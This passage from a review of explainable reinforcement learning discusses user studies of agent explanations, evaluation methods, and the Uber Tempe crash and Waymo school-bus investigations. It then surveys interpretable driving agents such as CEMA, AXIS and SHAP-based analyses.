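The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies (p < 0.001 each time). In study 1, the test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person with both explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person with only the bars about 76 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. This is better evidence for combining explanations than the tank game, because here the researchers directly compared people who had both explanations with people who had one.

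It's less clear what produced the gain. According to the description of the study materials, the bars shown on their own covered only the chosen action, while the combined display had bars for the alternative as well. If so, the combined group also had more reward information, and some of its lead could come from comparing two sets of bars rather than from the video. The tank game had a similar problem with its saliency maps. A group that saw bars for both actions but no video would separate these two effects.

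It is also unclear how often people would have been right by guessing. The paper's sample question offers two rewards, high speed or lane change, which suggests 50 per cent. If so, people with only COViz or only the bars did worse than chance. But Amitai and colleagues state that both groups did better than chance, which would make sense if people could also answer that the agent had no preference, as in the earlier study. The combination's lead is the same either way, but the chance level affects whether to conclude that each explanation was useful alone and more useful in combination, or that people learned almost nothing until they had both.

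When the researchers repeated the experiment with frequent scenes, the three types of explanation did about equally well on the informative scenes, but only the combination did better than chance on the less informative ones. Combining explanations may therefore help most when a single explanation leaves the answer unclear.

Amitai and colleagues make a similar suggestion about difficult agents, but their example is hard to check. They report the largest gain for Agent 1, whose strongest preference they describe as changing lanes, followed by being in the right-most lane. But their list of rewards gives Agent 1 the most points for being in the right-most lane, and the description fits Agent 3 instead.

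In Study 2, everyone saw the combination last, because the researchers thought it more natural to introduce it after its two parts. By then, people had done the task twice and had practised reading both the videos and the bars, so they might have done better with any explanation they saw next. But in Study 1, each person saw only one type of explanation and the results were almost the same, so practice is unlikely to explain most of the combination's advantage.

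### The explanation that people liked least

At the end of study 2, 28 of the 49 people (57 per cent) ranked COViz first among the three types of explanation, although it had led to the fewest correct answers. The combination had led to the most correct answers, but 26 people (53 per cent) ranked it last. One person called it "too confusing for me", while another, in study 1, said that the two explanations helped together and were more confusing separately.

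The order of presentation is a bigger problem for this ranking than for the scores. People may have been tired by the time they reached the combination, or impatient with a display that repeated two they had already seen. Study 1 can't rule this out, because each participant saw only one type of explanation. The satisfaction ratings differed less clearly than the ranking, with no significant differences in either study. The highest average in the table, 5.40, came from the summary-only group, which gave the fewest correct answers.

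Two other studies found the same mismatch. Septon and colleagues found that reward bars improved people's answers without making them more satisfied or confident than people who watched the HIGHLIGHTS videos. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how several agents coordinate, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it over a flowchart.

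*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* provides the most detailed evidence. In it, 100 people tried to identify which of four goals a Pac-Man agent had trained on: eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as soon as possible. Each person used four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

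| Explanation | Correct goals | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action, described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt that they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified far fewer goals from the description. When they were "very confident" in their answer, they were right 21 per cent of the time after reading the description (48 cases) and 60 per cent of the time after watching the video.

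SARFA came last here, although it had matched strong chess players' judgements well and had done best on one of the tests of faithfulness. For every goal, the most common answer among people who saw its maps was wrong. They seem to have expected each goal to depend on different parts of the screen from those that mattered to the network. A map can therefore be faithful to the agent and still mislead people about the agent's goal.

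The reward forecast mainly helped people recognise one goal, which was losing a life. They recognised it 50.5 per cent of the time, because the agent with that goal was the only one whose forecast included negative rewards. For the other three goals, they were close to chance. A forecast of many small positive rewards is hard to interpret without knowing what earns them, so people also needed information about the reward function.

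### Goals and plain-language answers alongside reward bars

In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) argue that reward bars are ambiguous unless people know where the agent is heading. Their agent has to visit two places, one on either side of it, and avoid an obstacle on the way to one of them. When it is in the middle, the bars slightly favour a step to the right and show that it gives the obstacle little weight. The agent could then continue to the right or turn back towards the obstacle, in which case an observer might want to step in.

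Their solution is a hierarchical agent that displays the destination its upper level has chosen next to reward bars, which have one component for progress and one for the obstacle. What the bars mean depends on the displayed goal. For the same step to the same place, the expected obstacle penalty was ten times as large when the obstacle lay between the agent and its goal as when it didn't.

Rietz and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about any explanation based on Q-values. Their agent's value estimates kept changing drastically long after it was succeeding almost every time, so stopping training at a different moment could produce quite different bars for an agent that performs equally well. The paper compares explanations by analysis and leaves a user study for later, so it shows why people might need to know the goal but not how much knowing it helps them.

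*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021) combined reward decomposition with written answers to questions about the policy of a simulated warehouse robot that has to work safely around people. Bars showing the decomposed rewards explained single decisions, and the written answers described what the robot generally does under given conditions. Together they revealed weaknesses in the policy, which is useful for debugging. Iucci also concludes that the explanations build trust, but the results come from analysing the robot's decisions rather than testing what users understood.

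### What would count as a better test

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure explainability, according to Qing and colleagues. Qing and colleagues divide the measures into subjective ones, which rely on human feedback, and objective ones, which use only outputs such as the agent's actions and rewards. A test in which a person gives an objectively right or wrong answer does not clearly fit either category.

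Gyevnar and Towers (2025) mainly recommend such tests in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. For debugging, they suggest measuring how well people predict the agent's next action, next sub-goal or overall goal, or identify what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For teamwork between people and agents, they suggest measuring how well the team does and how often its members get in each other's way. They would keep ratings as an additional measure, partly to check whether people's confidence matches their performance.

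Recent papers vary in how far they follow this advice. *ReShap* (2026) has people work out an agent's action from a readable policy and, in a separate task, rate how much they trust agents shown in video clips. *CausalXRL* (2026) asks people whether they feel they can predict the agents' next moves. The Pac-Man results are a reason not to treat that feeling as evidence that they can.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a baseline group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action. In the Pac-Man goal study, saliency maps did worse than this kind of baseline. The summary-only group in the first COViz study served a similar purpose by showing how much people learned just from watching the car.

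Prediction tests limit what an explanation can contain, which matters especially for multi-part explanations. Gyevnar and Towers point out that if people have to predict the next action, the explanation can't include it, and if they have to identify the goal, the explanation can't describe it fully. A complete explanation of the lane change would include the agent's goal, its next action and what it expects to happen. This would give away the answers to most of these questions, so a high score would only show that people had read the explanation.

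The experiments on reward bars avoided this by explaining only part of the loop, and they have other limits. They used crowd workers, most of whom knew little about AI, which suits research on passengers better than research on engineers. The motorway experiment and the first COViz study each left nearly a quarter of their participants out of the analysis. The driving was also very simple, with no cameras, pedestrians or junctions. None of the experiments showed people the observed state, the policy, the expected rewards and the agent's own predictions together.

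People also studied the explanations at their own pace, whereas a passenger in a moving car might have to use one immediately. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested immediate use in a cooking game with 38 people, most of whom had a lot of gaming experience. Their partner was a hierarchical agent that announced its current subtask, such as putting an onion in the pot, in text or speech. Pilot users had found constant announcements confusing, so the agent made them only at moments that mattered for coordination, and at most once every six seconds.

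People who received explanations scored 114 points on average, compared with 125 for those who didn't, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The groups with explanations improved faster from session to session, though this wasn't significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha note that the study was too small to detect effects of this size. Spoken explanations also weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent. The agent chose its subtask again at every step and sometimes changed it midway, so it could announce a subtask accurately and then switch to a different one.

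Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone repair an agent. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, cite an earlier experiment on a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Altered game states that changed the agent's behaviour raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57 to 90 per cent. The paper proposes comparing many explanation methods by how much they help with repairs. An AI coding agent would receive a broken agent and an explanation method, use the method within a budget, and submit a repair. The score would be the repaired agent's performance, and a control would attempt the same repair without an explanation method.

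This avoids the drawback of prediction tests, because an explanation can fully describe the agent's goal and next action without revealing the repair. The planned faults affect different parts of the loop. In one, the discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99. In another, a temperature sensor in a data centre reads 5°C too high, and in a third, a cooling agent trained on summer weather has to work in winter. Someone with only reward bars might see that the agent expects the wrong things without knowing which fault is responsible. Rachum and colleagues have so far published the design but no results, and a method that helps a coding agent may not help a person. The design accepts any method that someone can package, so it could compare a combination of explanations with each one alone.

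## What investigations of driving failures had to explain

When a self-driving car fails on a real road, investigators have to trace the causes through every part of the system that contributed. Two American cases have detailed public records. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses.

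The Tempe car, run by Uber's self-driving division, had separate components for recognising objects, predicting their paths and planning its own route, plus emergency rules that engineers had specified. It was not controlled by a single agent trained by reinforcement learning. Waymo's filings also describe separate features and do not explain how the company trained them. The two cases are therefore evidence about what an explanation of driving has to cover, but they don't test any of the explanation methods.

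### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crossing. Uber's modified Volvo was driving itself towards her at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the collision from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

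| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Stationary or along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
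| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounded, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based its predictions on an object's previous positions and on a typical goal for that kind of object, and it discarded the previous positions whenever the classification changed. The classification changed several times as the woman walked steadily across the road, and each time the software treated her as a new object that had not yet moved. When a classification lasted long enough to establish a direction, the software predicted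 that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary.

The software might have predicted the crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it didn't. It also had no built-in assumption that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised an emergency. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, so the car suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not do so, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

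The late recognition of the emergency probably mattered more than the second of suppressed braking. The recorded speeds imply that the car had about 22 metres left when it recognised the emergency. Uber let deceleration build up by only 5 m/s² per second, to a maximum of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, a car that started braking immediately within those limits would still have hit the pedestrian at between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on build-up to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to between 20 and 25 mph.

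Uber also changed the software to keep an object's previous positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

Two safeguards could have made up for the software's mistakes. The first was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated its braking with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

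The other safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed that she hadn't. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

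### Where the Tempe findings belong in the loop

Uber's system had no reward function in the reinforcement learning sense, but most of the findings have a fairly close counterpart in the agent-environment loop.

| Finding | Closest part of the loop | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The classification kept changing | Observed state | Why a new label made a moving person appear stationary |
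| The software discarded her earlier positions | Observed state | Why it expected her to follow the lane once it had a direction |
| The software did not expect pedestrians to cross there | Transition dynamics | Why it never classified her as a pedestrian |
| The car suppressed braking, then planned only a gradual slowdown | Policy | Why it recognised the emergency so late |
| Uber wanted to avoid false alarms | Reward function | Why nothing else stopped the car when the alarm was real |
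| Volvo's braking was off and the operator was looking down | Outside the loop | Why the car needed someone to intervene |

Without the discarded positions, the car could not determine her speed, just as speed can't be determined from a single frame of Pac-Man. An explanation of the classifications alone would miss this and suggest that the engineers needed a better classifier. But a car that kept the positions might have predicted the crossing even with the wrong label.

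Suppose someone had applied the earlier explanation methods to a learning agent that made the same mistakes. A saliency map might have highlighted the woman for several seconds, because changes to her part of the image changed the agent's outputs. Reward bars might have shown almost no expected loss from a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, because the predicted paths did not cross. Both explanations could have been faithful, but an investigator would still have needed the path predictions to reconcile them.

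Even an explanation of the whole loop would have left out much of what the NTSB found. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company trained its operators for such encounters but didn't design the software to account for them. In autumn 2017, it also reduced the crew from two people to one. Managers and engineers made these decisions, so an investigator can't find them in the agent's states, predictions or rewards.

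### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation the following month (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo explained the problem in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars had a feature that stopped them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused the problem only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then wrongly classified themselves as blocking a school bus and moved off to clear its path while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

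The explanation needs both the changed prediction and the priority on clearing the way. The priority explains why a car that misjudged the bus would drive past it, but the priority was there before the behaviour began. The changed prediction explains why it began when it did. Waymo's remedy changed the priority so that cars would no longer put getting out of the way above staying stopped for a bus with active signals. The company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

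The incidents continued on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

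To a bystander, this would have looked much like the earlier failures, with a car stopping and then setting off too soon. But the preliminary findings suggest that a person gave the car a wrong answer, a cause the recall explanation did not cover. A record of the car's inputs would have to include that answer, and an investigator would also want to know what the agent could see and why the car needed to ask.

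Both federal investigations have since progressed. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

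The recall query does not establish that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so most incidents could have occurred after the remedy even if their rate had dropped. The NTSB's investigation began in January 2026, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, so a final report is unlikely before 2027.

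### What the rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on-road performance. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the vehicles must also record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human. An earlier draft centred on a "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

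These summaries mention no duty to explain individual decisions. The recorded data would help, but an investigator would still have to reconstruct the decision, as in Tempe.

Countries adopted the same rules under two agreements. Under one, to which the EU and Britain belong, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the other, which has no such arrangement. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official told AFP he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM gave an effective date about a month after the vote. On the official's timetable, the rules are not yet in force in early December 2026.

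EU Regulation 2022/1426 already sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, including requirements to record data and report incidents. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard based on careful and competent human drivers and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in 2027.

In the United States, a standing order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

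Regulators make their most detailed demands for explanation after they open an investigation. In December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter about the school buses, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For each incident, it asked for video synchronised with the car's planned paths, the predicted paths of other road users, and their speeds. It also asked for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each collision or possible traffic violation. If the video did not make the behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced the decision.

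This is in effect a request for a multi-part explanation, covering what the car observed, what it expected to happen and what it planned to do. Other questions in the letter concerned remote assistance and the reasons for each relevant design change since March 2020, so they also covered the priorities behind the car's behaviour.

### Different readers of the same failure

Accident investigators need the broadest account, because any contributing cause may lead to a safety recommendation. The NTSB does not assign legal blame and cannot enforce its recommendations (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Its Tempe report could therefore cover radar data, Uber's supervision of its staff and Arizona's oversight of testing.

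A regulator has to decide whether a fault affects a whole fleet and whether the manufacturer has fixed it. It can't settle either question from a single incident, however well explained. In its letter, NHTSA also asked for the software version involved in each incident and how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

Engineers need to know which change would have prevented the failure without causing others. For Uber, that meant rerunning the crash with new software and checking that the car didn't start braking for hazards that weren't there. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

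People who supervise a car need less information than investigators do, but they need it sooner. The alert in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on. A warning four seconds earlier that the car could not identify an object ahead might have made the operator look up, even if it did not explain the path predictions. The remote agent in Michigan had to answer a yes-or-no question about the bus, and a wrong answer was enough to send the car past it.

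Passengers probably need something different again, although these investigations offer little direct evidence. A passenger waiting behind a school bus may want to know that the car has detected the stop arm and will remain stopped. If the car moves anyway, they need a way to stop it or call for help more than they need an explanation of its priorities. After a crash, they may well want the investigator's full explanation.

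### Whether testing can replace explanation

Many people would accept a car they could not understand if it reliably crashed less often than human drivers. On this view, the safety case should rest on tests and accident statistics, and explanations can be left to the engineers who find them useful. The UN rules partly reflect this view, since they require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

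Waymo has defended itself along these lines. When it announced the recall, it said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Its chief safety officer told CBS News that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He added that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Waymo has an interest in this argument, but it is a serious one, because explaining one failure does not show how often failures happen, and a convincing explanation can distract from a poor record.

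Waymo had about two dozen recorded bus violations in Austin by January 2026, but human drivers make far more journeys there, so the totals can't be compared directly. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both Waymo and human drivers.

Rare events are harder to assess from test mileage. Uber's 50,000 trips around the 11.2-mile Tempe route come to about 560,000 miles. If a fleet drives $n$ miles without killing anyone, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its death rate is about $3/n$ per mile. For 560,000 miles, that limit is about one death per 190,000 miles, whereas human drivers in the United States average tens of millions of miles per death. Uber's earlier incidents were also of little use as a warning. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, another vehicle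 hit the test car.

Waymo's school bus failures followed a software release in August 2025. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by that July, which makes its statistics much more informative, but miles driven with the old version provided little evidence of how the new one would behave around buses. Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem at all, because no bus incident led to a collision. A tester who knew that the release changed how cars predicted other drivers' intentions would have known to look for situations that depended on those predictions.

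A statistical comparison can also take the disputed decision for granted. In Santa Monica, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car. Waymo said that its vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that its model predicted an attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that NHTSA's investigation also covers how the car is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. A more cautious driver might have been going slower than 17 mph before the child appeared, and a comparison that starts from the same speed can't show whether the car should have been going slower too.

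Explanations also need checking against statistics. Waymo found a plausible cause for the school bus failures, changed the software to address it and reported an improvement. Only further incidents, recorded largely by cameras on the buses, showed that the cars were still passing them.

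## Driving agents built to explain several parts

After the Tempe crash, investigators had to reconstruct from recorded data what the car detected and where it expected the pedestrian to go. Some research systems produce this kind of information as the agent drives, or simulate it afterwards when someone asks. Most of this work is in simulation. The systems differ in which parts of the loop they cover and whether they show how one part affects another.

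### A map decoded from the agent's state

In *Interpretable End-to-End Urban Autonomous Driving With Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Tomizuka trained an agent in the driving simulator CARLA. The virtual town was 400 metres across, with about 6 km of road and 100 other vehicles. The agent received a front camera image and a top-down image of readings from lidar, a laser scanner, with its planned route marked on it. It compressed the 24,576 numbers in these two images into a "latent state" of 288 numbers, none of which had a preassigned meaning.

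Several networks work with this latent state, written $z_t$:

1. **Inference.** One network combines the previous latent state, the last action $a_t$ and the new sensor readings $x_{t+1}$ into the new latent state. Information carries over from step to step, so the state can include speed.
2. **Dynamics.** Another network predicts the next latent state from $z_t$ and $a_t$ alone, before the new readings arrive.
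3. **Policy.** The policy network turns $z_t$ into control commands.
4. **Decoding.** A further network turns $z_t$ into a bird's-eye map, $m_t$, of the road, the lane markings, the route, the agent's car and the vehicles around it.

During training, the researchers supply the correct maps. Afterwards the agent has to produce them from its sensors. Apart from a term for the first step, training maximises the sum over time of

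$$\log p(x_t \mid z_t) + \log p(m_t \mid z_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, x_{t+1}, a_t)\,\|\,p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big)$$

The first two terms are large when the latent state contains enough information to redraw the sensor images and the map. The last term measures how much the state inferred from the new readings differs from the forecast made without them, so subtracting it encourages accurate forecasts.

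The policy learns at the same time, from a reward that mostly favours speed. At each step the car earns points equal to its speed in metres per second, loses 10 points if it exceeds 8 m/s and loses 200 if it crashes. It also receives smaller penalties for leaving the lane and for steering sharply.

The agent earned far more reward than four standard reinforcement learning methods, most of which barely worked. A version trained without the maps also beat all four, so the agent didn't need a readable map to drive well. The comparison used average reward, which doesn't show how often each agent crashed.

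Chen and colleagues measured the maps' accuracy by comparing each one with the correct map, pixel by pixel. The average difference was 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this highly accurate, but an average over the whole map is a poor measure of how accurately it shows individual vehicles. If a car covers 20 of the map's 4,096 pixels, leaving it out adds at most 0.005 to the average difference.

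The maps are more informative about particular crashes. In one, the agent hit a vehicle at a junction, and the decoded map didn't show that vehicle. In another, a vehicle was partly in the agent's lane, but the map showed it in its own lane. The researchers suggest that the first error came from low-resolution sensor images and the second from training data in which vehicles nearly always kept to their lanes. The two errors need different repairs, as with the missed motorcycle.

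The map therefore covers what the agent has perceived. Decoding a series of states predicted by the dynamics network into future maps could also show what the agent predicts. In the lorry example, these maps would show whether the agent predicts that the car on the left will slow down.

But neither the map nor the forecasts explain the decision. The policy's input is the 288 numbers, not the map, so its actions might not depend on a vehicle the map shows, or might depend on information the map leaves out. It also chooses its action without using the forecasts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no intuition about how the agent makes decisions. Researchers could investigate this by editing the latent state until a vehicle disappears from the map and checking whether the car drives differently, much as Bush and colleagues edited plans in Sokoban.

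The explanations also leave out the reward. It has separate terms for speed, collisions and lane-keeping, but the agent learns one Q-value that combines them. Reward decomposition would be a natural addition.

### Which inputs change the speed

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering explain the step that the map leaves out, but for a much simpler task. Their agent controls only the speed of a car on a single-lane road with changing speed limits. It chooses a number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). Its seven inputs are the car's speed and previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them.

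Their method, SHAP, divides the chosen action among the inputs:

$$f(x) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{7} \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the action, $\phi_0$ is what the network would output with none of the inputs revealed, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of input $i$. The contribution is the average change in the output when that input is revealed, over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

Suppose there are only two inputs, the speed and the speed limit. The output is 0.1 with neither known, 0.7 with only the speed limit known, −0.1 with only the speed known, and 0.3 with both. Revealing the speed limit adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.5. By the same calculation, the contribution of the speed is −0.3. Adding both contributions to the starting value of 0.1 gives 0.3.

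At one point on the test route, shortly after the speed limit had risen, the agent accelerated as hard as it could. The current speed limit contributed 1.45 to this action, and everything else, including the starting value, contributed −0.45. Liessner and colleagues also coloured each input by its contribution over the whole route. A low speed pushed the agent towards accelerating, a lower limit just ahead pushed it towards slowing down, and the second limit ahead had little effect.

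They also found from the SHAP values that the agent tended to keep accelerating if it was already accelerating. They explained this by pointing to the reward function, which penalises jerky driving. The SHAP values could not have shown the reason.

This method depends on named inputs. Applied to the latent state in CARLA, it would produce 288 contributions from numbers that a person can't interpret. Liessner and colleagues leave explaining agents with many inputs to future work. They judged whether the explanations made sense to someone who knows about driving, but did not test them on users.

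### Finding causes by replaying the traffic

A passenger who asks why the car changed lanes may want to know both what it gained and what the other traffic had to do with it. CEMA, a system by Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, answers both parts by replaying the scene with variations:

1. Return the simulated traffic to a moment before the lane change.
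2. Simulate 100 continuations. The other vehicles head for different plausible destinations, and the car changes lanes in some continuations but not in others.
3. Compare the average rewards with and without the lane change, separately for journey time, collisions and other kinds of reward. The largest difference indicates the purpose of the action.
4. Fit a simple statistical model that predicts from the behaviour of the vehicles whether the car changes lanes. The features with the most weight indicate the causes in the traffic.

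In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down. CEMA explains that changing lanes shortens the journey and, in response to a follow-up question, that the other vehicle will be slower because it is about to turn right. These explanations connect the reward with the expected behaviour of the traffic, which neither the bird's-eye map nor the SHAP values do.

CEMA found the causes that experts had given in all four test scenarios. In a version of one scenario with 20 vehicles and 180 features, it still identified the most important ones. The tests used a planner that searches through simulated futures, not a network trained by reinforcement learning, though in principle CEMA works with any agent for which there is a suitable simulator. The tests also gave the car full knowledge of the other vehicles' positions and speeds, so they don't show what happens when its sensors miss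 a vehicle.

Another weakness is that step 3 treats the lane change as if it were assigned at random, as in a medical trial, although the car's choice may depend on the traffic. If the car changes lanes mainly when the vehicle ahead brakes, those journeys may be slower overall. The lane change could then appear to add time even though it saved some.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested the explanations in two surveys. In the first, 54 people watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). When the researchers did not highlight which explanations were CEMA's, the gap was 0.22 points, which was significant.

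People who rated their trust in self-driving cars after reading the explanations gave slightly higher ratings than those who rated it before (a difference of 0.11, p < 0.05). But humans wrote 25 of the 30 explanations in each pool, so this doesn't isolate the effect of CEMA. The surveys also didn't test whether anyone could predict the car's behaviour better. Trust remained low, and several participants said they would prefer more cautious driving. Explaining risky driving accurately may not overcome that objection.

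### A language model that questions the simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents a later system, AXIS, in which a language model selects which variations to simulate. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, or make one behave differently, and then read a description of the result. It can do this for up to ten rounds before writing its final explanation.

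The researchers tried five language models on 10 driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, read each explanation and chose the car's goal and next action, each from four options. The researchers compared these explanations with ones that the same models wrote without the simulator.

| Model writing the explanation | Goal correct, without and with AXIS | Next action correct, without and with AXIS |
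|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, the judge was right about 56 per cent of the goals and 53 per cent of the actions. AXIS improved accuracy on goals for four models, but on actions for only two. The samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, and if so, GPT-4.1 improved by three questions on each measure.

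AXIS also raised the judge's ratings of correctness for all five models, for example from 3.59 to 4.23 out of 5 for o4-mini. The comparison favors AXIS, because Gyevnár and colleagues reported the best explanation from all the rounds, about five on average, and chose it partly by these same ratings. The judge's standards may also differ from people's, since it often marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, which a passenger may not need.

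### Driving models that write their reasons

CEMA and AXIS use a separate system to produce explanations after the event. Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, take camera images as input and write a short text giving a reason before they output a path for the car. The text can mention any part of the loop, including the car's observations, predictions and planned actions, so it looks like a ready-made multi-part explanation.

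NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) trains a driving model on recorded human driving. For each clip, annotators first watched the two seconds before a decision and marked anything that might have influenced it. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the driver's decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence linking it to its causes. Language models such as GPT-5 labelled further clips in a similar way. These explanations are therefore an observer's interpretation of someone else's driving. The model learns to imitate them, so the explanations it writes need not describe its own computation.

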